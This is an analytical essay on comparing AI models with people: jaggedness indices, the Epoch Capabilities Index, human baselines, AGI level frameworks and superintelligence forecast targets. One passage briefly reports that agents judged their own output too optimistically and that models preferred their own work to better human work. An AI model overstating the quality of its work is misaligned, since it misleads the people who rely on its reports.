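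The trend depended heavily on how the models were compared with humans. Since December 2025 the best models' compute multiplier had doubled every 3 months. Their final scores relative to the expert's, which ignore how quickly the models reached them, had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste in large-scale research improves as fast as it does on eight small problems with clear scores.

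| Test | Human standard | What counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, October 2025 | One experienced professional's work | Experts prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | 47.6% |
| Remote Labor Index, November 2026 | A freelancer's successful project | A client would accept the AI's work | 41.3% |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | What Epoch expects of employees | Share of required points met | 82%, with no task fully met |
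| TasteVal, October 2026 | The best of at least two experts | Computing needed to reach the same score | 2.3 times as efficient |

### Putting a number on jaggedness

A single average hides how uneven a model is, so Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index. For each task, they first express the model's score in human terms:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The index is the standard deviation of z across tasks, with z limited to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme result can't dominate. It is zero if a model is above people by the same amount on every task, or below them by the same amount on every task.

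The example uses two Google models and two tests. On a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 against a human average of 6.24, a z-score of 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, a z-score of −1.02. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47 and an index of 0.91, so by this measure the newer model was less jagged.

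Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, and the numbers depend heavily on the comparison groups. The mathematics average comes from students who had qualified for a difficult contest, while the puzzle average comes from a broader group. Most adults would solve almost none of the contest problems, so compared with them, both models would presumably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. The index would then be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one.

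The tests' maximum scores also affect the index. A perfect model would have a z of 2.50 on the contest and 1.57 on the puzzles, so its index would be 0.47 even though it had no weakness on either. The index fell from 1.50 to 0.91 partly because Gemini's mathematics score was already near the maximum. A useful index would need many more tasks and harder ones, all scored against the same people.

### Where the unevenness comes from

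One possible cause is training that rewards models for answers a computer can check. Morris and colleagues suggest that it may increase jaggedness, because models improve at whatever the rewards measure. Epoch's results fit this explanation, since models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. But it can't be the only cause, because some of the freelance projects that models failed, such as music transcription, have answers that are fairly easy to check. The Center for AI Safety also attributes failures partly to weak computer skills, which more training on checkable tasks might fix.

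Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, blame gaps in the training data. Text and images record what people produced but seldom how they noticed a mistake or changed their approach. Mineault and colleagues had models build a web application for practicing chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but filled the application with impossible positions, even though they had already loaded a chess library that could have checked them.

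Mineault and colleagues find a similar weakness in METR's data, using the ratio of a model's 80% time horizon to its 50% horizon. If an AI were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, the ratio would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. A lower ratio means that success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer. Since GPT-4, the ratio has been about 0.2, while the 50% horizon has grown 240-fold. METR's human participants had a ratio of 0.04. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models now make fewer mistakes per step but are still much worse than people at recovering from them.

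The human figure is doubtful because it includes METR's unreliable data on human failures, and failures on short tasks lower the ratio. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also casts doubt on the claim that the gap has not closed since GPT-4. It found that, as tasks got longer, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell almost as slowly as people's.

Joshua Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* explains why unevenness could persist even as models improve everywhere. Gans treats a model's knowledge as a set of pylons holding up a bridge. The model is reliable near a pylon and less reliable in the middle of a long span. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Users therefore run into a model's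 weaknesses more often than they would expect from its average score.

Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 meters. The average span underfoot halves to 3.4 meters, but the user still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. In Gans's terms, larger models become more reliable without becoming less jagged. This follows from the assumption that new knowledge shortens every gap in the same proportion. Developers would reduce jaggedness if they found the longest gaps and trained the model on those first, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so. Gans's model also implies that a user who needs spans under 6 meters would reject the first bridge and accept the second, so work that AI is too unreliable for today can become suitable even if its abilities remain just as uneven.

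### From simple errors to poor judgment

People who think jaggedness will persist can point to AI's strange mistakes. In The Yale Review, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell describes a test in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school math problems. One problem asked how many kiwis someone had picked and mentioned that five were rather small. In 2025, every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on these problems than on the originals. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem.

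Most of Mitchell's examples come from models that were at least a year old by late 2026. In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, who helped run the consultant experiment, described the best models as a "Jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to tell where they worked (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *The Shape of AI* that December, he still called the jagged frontier a key feature of AI (Mollick, 2025).

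In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (November 2026) judged Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Its remaining weaknesses were in taste and judgment rather than simple errors. Mollick asked it to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick's checks found no major errors, but the first version was dull and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also explained poems confidently without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

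These are one user's impressions of tasks that Mollick chose, with no blind comparison, so they can't show how often Fable 5.2 matches experts. Other evidence supports them, however. Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, and the Center for AI Safety added its critic because agents were too optimistic about what they had produced. Models also still make simple mistakes. Only weeks before Mollick's essay, GPT-6 Astra made a basic error in setting up an experiment, a limit on answer length that spoiled 22% of its runs.

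The evidence best supports a view between the two. The range of work that AI can do to a professional standard has widened very quickly, and newer models are less likely to fail at things a child could do. The remaining failures are harder to see, because a client can spot an empty folder at once but needs some expertise to notice that an analysis has missed the point. The consultants in 2023 had the same difficulty with GPT-4's plausible but wrong answer.

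Faults that take minutes to fix also matter less for forecasts of assisted work than for forecasts of full automation. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business and thought its plan was worth a real attempt if a person put in a few hours of work a week. The Remote Labor Index counts a project that needs an hour of a freelancer's corrections as a failure, the same as one the AI could not begin. The 41.3% therefore does not estimate how many more projects a freelancer could finish with AI's help.

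## Scales that place AI at human levels

Tests of paid work compare AI with professionals in one occupation at a time. Some researchers want a single scale that covers many kinds of task and includes both people and AI, so that a forecaster could estimate when models will reach, for example, the level of a domain expert. These scales compare models with each other fairly well, but they are less reliable for placing people, because different things are hard for people and for models.

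### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Developers report each model's scores on only some benchmarks and drop a benchmark once models approach its ceiling, so models released a few years apart may have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by linking tests through the models that took them. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B connects A to C. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, and fitted one formula to all of them:

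expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. This is the Rasch model with a slope added and with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the version that Epoch AI keeps up to date. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each AI system.

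A benchmark's slope matters for forecasts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, going from 20% to 80% takes two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. Someone who watched only ARC-AGI might think that AI had suddenly sped up.

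Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully describes a model, and chose one for simplicity. It predicts most benchmark scores reasonably well, but some companies' models have scores that differ from the predictions. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which tests the ability to identify where a photograph was taken. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

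### Adding people as if they were models

Before Epoch AI renumbered the scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a capability of 2.54, which means little to most readers. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab therefore collected human scores from published studies and entered each group of people into the data as if it were another model.

| Group | Estimated capability | Number of test scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
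| Average human | 0.55 | 3 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 4 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 3 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 2 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 2 |

By these figures, models passed the average person in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. The lab's strongest model, GPT-5, had a capability of 2.81. The lab extended the trend and forecast that models would match the top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. Ho and colleagues had measured slower progress of 0.55 units a year, which would put the date in autumn 2028.

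The human groups behind the ten-month interval are loosely defined. The top performers are two people, a leading GeoBench player and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist who took the MATH benchmark. One of the committee's two scores, on a finance benchmark, is actually the rate at which human experts agreed with one another.

The domain experts' level also depends on the study. Experts scored 81.2% on GPQA Diamond in the original study and 69.7% in a later one with experts recruited by OpenAI. If GPQA's slope lies between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, this difference corresponds to 3 to 8 ECI points, or about three to seven months of progress. Skilled people from other fields scored 21.9%, below the 25% that guessing would give. GPQA's designers chose questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, which widens the gap between the two groups.

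A reader of the lab's work objected that average people are still employable, so AI cannot have passed them. The lab replied that its claim was about accuracy on closed-ended technical tests, and that expert-level scores do not mean models can replace experts at work.

### Where a single axis breaks down

To get the ranking in the table, the lab had to leave out 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, the average person ranked above the domain experts. The formula estimates a benchmark's difficulty mostly from models' scores, and models did badly on tests of common sense and simple physics, so it rates these as hard, even though three volunteers got every question right on one of them. Experts mostly took science tests on which average people would have done badly, but average people rarely took those tests.

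When the lab filled in estimates for the missing scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average person, who still ranked too high. More data would help, but it can't solve the whole problem, because the formula gives a test-taker with a higher C a higher expected score on every benchmark. Many models do worse than people on visual puzzles but better than most people on science questions, so the formula will be wrong about one of these tests no matter who gets the higher C.

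Dropping the tests that people find easy restores the expected order, but it also removes many of the tests on which models do worst relative to people. The dates when models passed each group therefore reflect the subjects where AI is strongest.

By the end of August 2026, the lab had built a new version that gives every person and model four abilities instead of one:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × S(a1θ1 + a2θ2 + a3θ3 + a4θ4 − d)

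The four θ values are the test-taker's abilities, and the a values describe how much the benchmark draws on each. d is the benchmark's difficulty, g is the score from pure guessing, and S is the same S-shaped curve as before, S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Two abilities are enough for a person to outscore a model on one test and score lower than it on another. Suppose the person has an ability of 2 in puzzles and −2 in science, while the model has −1 in puzzles and 2 in science. On a puzzle test with d = 0 and no gain from guessing, the person's expected score is 88% and the model's is 27%. On a four-option science test, also with d = 0, the person's is 34% and the model's is 91%.

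The lab named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most heavily on each one:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, visual physics puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, coding projects | About level with skilled generalists |
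| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, since nobody had run current models on the tests that define it best |

If the trends continued, models would match domain experts on fluid intelligence in spring 2027 and pass a committee of experts on agentic work in mid-2027. A forecaster who used the single axis would have concluded that models had passed domain experts in 2025. On the new version, they had done so in science but not in puzzles, and the lab cautions that the science tests mainly reward wide recall.

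The new version needs more assumptions than the old one. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and when the lab fitted the four-axis formula without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes. The lab then required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill, which fixes the order of some human groups in advance, and assumed that each new model in a series tends to improve on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence but close to passing every human group on agentic work, so the data are not enough to settle either comparison.

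### Rescaling tests to the world's population

All these scores come from whoever happened to take the tests. Romero and colleagues propose measuring every ability against the population of the whole world instead. Their scale turns the share of people who would succeed at a task into a level:

level = −log_B(share of the world's population who would succeed)

With a base B of 10, one person in ten can do a level-1 task and one in a thousand can do a level-3 task. Unlike percentiles, this scale makes the step from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand as large as the step from one in ten to one in a hundred.

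Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimated the shares. They used questions from two international school assessments, PISA and TIMSS, and three other sources, including an open reasoning test called ICAR. A language model rated how much each question required each of 18 abilities, from reasoning to attention. Other language models estimated the worldwide success rate on each question from the question itself, the success rate of the group that had taken it, and a description of that group.

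To check this method, the researchers had the models predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On ICAR the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for using the subgroup's own rate unadjusted. On TIMSS the average error was 12 to 16 points, and the predictions correlated less well with the true rates (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroups' unadjusted rates did (0.83), so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. Estimating the world's success rate from a sample of schoolchildren requires a much larger extrapolation than in either check.

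Romero and colleagues also found that the same level is rarer among people for some abilities than for others. The original ratings used a base of 10 for every ability, but the estimated base was about 32 for volume (roughly, how much material a task involves), 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. Level 3 therefore corresponds to about one person in 33,000 for volume, one in 5,000 for attention and one in 130 for knowledge. An AI at level 3 in all three would look evenly balanced on the old scale but would be much more exceptional in volume than in knowledge. For comprehension, the base was close to 1, so questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people.

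These figures are provisional because few questions were at the hardest levels. For social understanding, the fitted line sloped the wrong way. The proposal makes clear whom an AI is being compared with, but so far most of the estimates of how those people would perform have come from language models.

### Percentile bands and cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind has proposed two scales for general AI, based on different groups of people. Its 2023 "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) framework mostly used percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. "Emerging" AI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" AI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. The framework applied these levels separately to narrow and general systems, and listed Deep Blue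 as a narrow Virtuoso system.

The band depends on who counts as skilled. GPT-4's bar exam score could belong in four of the five:

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile | Band |
|---|---|---|
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | Emerging |
| First-time takers | about 62nd | Competent |
| February 2019 candidates in Illinois | about 90th | Expert |
| All adults | presumably above the 99th | Virtuoso |

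People who passed are probably the closest match to "skilled adults", so GPT-4 would rate just short of Competent on this exam. The last row is an implausible reading of the 2023 framework, because most adults have never studied law. But its comparison group resembles the one in Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

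That sample suits the newer framework, which measures ten mental faculties instead of occupational skills: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Almost every adult uses these every day, so a typical adult is a useful reference for memory but not for law. The resulting profile shows, for each faculty, the share of the sample that the AI outperforms. There is no overall band, so a weak score in one faculty remains visible even when others are strong.

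An AI that outperformed the median person on all ten faculties would be unlike a typical person, because few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one adult in 1,024 would be. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, which is consistent with one factor explaining about half the variation in people's scores, one adult in 11 would be. A forecaster who defines human-level AI as "at least median at everything" is therefore using a standard that most adults would not meet.

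The 2026 framework is still a plan, and its published profiles are for hypothetical systems. Its designers see large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also recommend testing each AI along with its built-in tools, though they admit this is a bit like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

### Forecast targets based on differences between people

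Metaculus's SAT math target for general AI is the 75th percentile among people who take the test, or 600 points. If half of an age group took the test and nobody who skipped it would have scored 600 or more, a score of 600 would be above 87.5% of the whole age group.

The 2020 Metaculus question on general AI avoids this problem by setting fixed thresholds, including an average of 90% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from 57 subjects. According to the lab's data, domain experts score about 90% and crowd workers 34.5%. A fixed threshold doesn't change with the comparison group, but it still reflects somebody's view of human performance. Few people, if any, have expert knowledge in all 57 subjects.

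The AI Futures Project instead uses the gap between people's skill levels. It defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher the same way, using the researchers at a leading AI company.

Chess shows how much depends on who counts as a professional. Kasparov's record rating was 2851. If professionals are grandmasters with a median rating of about 2500, the gap is 351 points, and twice that puts the target at 3553. If they are all players rated 2200 or more, whose median is about 2300, the gap is 551 and the target is 3953. The best program reached 3558 on the Swedish list in July 2020. It had therefore just met the definition for grandmasters but was almost 400 points short of the other target, or more than eight years of progress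 at the 47 points a year that programs were gaining. (The Swedish list and human ratings are only loosely comparable.)

A stronger comparison group makes a percentile target harder to reach, but it makes the target under this definition easier because it narrows the gap between the median and the best.

### Order without distance

The chess example relied on measuring a gap and doubling it. Many critics argue that most measures of AI capability don't allow this, because they can rank systems but not show how far apart they are. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob compares benchmark scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, which stretches some parts and squeezes others. For example, FrontierMath has about 300 problems. If a new model solves 60 more than the last one, it may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60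 similar problems.

The same objection applies to the ECI. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the benchmark scores alone can't establish this. Let c = e^C and d = e^D, and the index's formula becomes:

expected score = c^α / (c^α + d^α)

This version predicts the same scores, but adding a fixed amount to C multiplies c by a fixed factor. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. If a model with an ECI of 140 had a one-hour horizon, models at 150 and 160 would have horizons of about 4 and 16 hours. The two steps are equal on the index, but the second is four times as large in hours. The same models therefore show steady progress when plotted on the index and explosive growth when plotted in hours.

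The choice of scale affects forecast targets too. Elo ratings can also be expressed as strengths, where doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any given opponent. On that scale, Kasparov is about 7.5 times as strong as a 2500-rated grandmaster. Adding twice the difference between them to Kasparov's strength gives a target equivalent to an Elo rating of about 3026, which programs would have reached around 2009. In Elo points, the same definition gave 3553, which programs reached in 2020, about 11 years later.

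Critics also suspect that new benchmarks distort trends. According to Epoch AI, the best models gained 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. At about the same time, researchers introduced many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest, so some of the faster growth could come from the choice of tests. Vaintrob doubts that combining benchmarks removes such biases, because 20 benchmarks that show the same trend may be worth only about three independent ones.

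Defenders can reply that a forecast doesn't need true units. Extending a straight line in C predicts the same future benchmark scores as extending the matching exponential curve in c. The choice of unit affects claims such as "AI is halfway to expert level" or "progress is accelerating", but not a prediction that a model will score 80% on a named test next year. Order is also enough for many milestones, such as Deep Blue beating Kasparov, which can be confirmed without a unit of chess ability.

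There is also evidence that the index captures more than the tests it includes. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, although they hadn't used task lengths to build it. On the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median was 62%. These results support using the index to predict performance on similar work, but they don't show that its units are equal.

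A commenter on Vaintrob's essay suggests that the best practical measure is the share of people an AI outperforms on a task that matters. This measure has a clear meaning once the task and the group are named, and it works well in the middle of the human range. But it stops at 100%, so it can't show how much a chess program improved after it began beating everyone. Romero and colleagues' logarithmic levels extend the scale only a little further. With a base of 10, the best performer among eight billion people is just below level 10, and nobody ranks higher to compare with.

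Vaintrob is more comfortable with measures that have their own units, such as Elo ratings, hours of human work and the time people save by using AI, and also recommends tracking specific milestones and economic effects. These take longer to collect, and each covers less than a general index. For a forecast about jobs or research output, I expect them to be worth the extra time, because a forecaster using a general index would have to convert its points into those outcomes.

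### What a good human baseline requires

Better units would not fix a poor human comparison. Wei and colleagues (2025) concluded that existing human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI, as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab notes. Romero and colleagues list several problems: samples that were small or chosen for convenience, different test questions for people and models, and no reporting of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues propose a checklist for researchers. The STREAM reporting standard has a similar aim for chemical and biological tests.

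Sample size limits what a percentile can mean. If an AI outperforms every one of n randomly chosen people, one can be 95% confident that it outperforms at least this share of the group:

share = 0.05^(1/n)

If an AI beats all ten people in a random sample of skilled adults, the result shows with 95% confidence only that it outperforms at least 74% of skilled adults. Showing with the same confidence that an AI is in the Expert band (90th percentile) of the 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework takes at least 29 skilled people, and the Virtuoso band (99th percentile) takes 299, even if the AI beats all of them. Many of the expert baselines behind claims about AI are smaller than that.

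*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also asks for private test questions, so that models can't have seen the answers, and for an independent party to check the tests and results. It recommends several formats for each ability, because a test's format can affect people and AI differently. Repeated runs matter too, as they did on Codeforces.

The trouble with the human groups on the ECI shows that researchers need to give the same people both the tests humans find easy and the ones they find hard. A checklist for a single benchmark could easily miss this requirement. If the volunteers who solved every physics puzzle had also taken GPQA, and the GPQA experts had also done the puzzles, the lab could have measured how the groups compare instead of assuming part of the answer.
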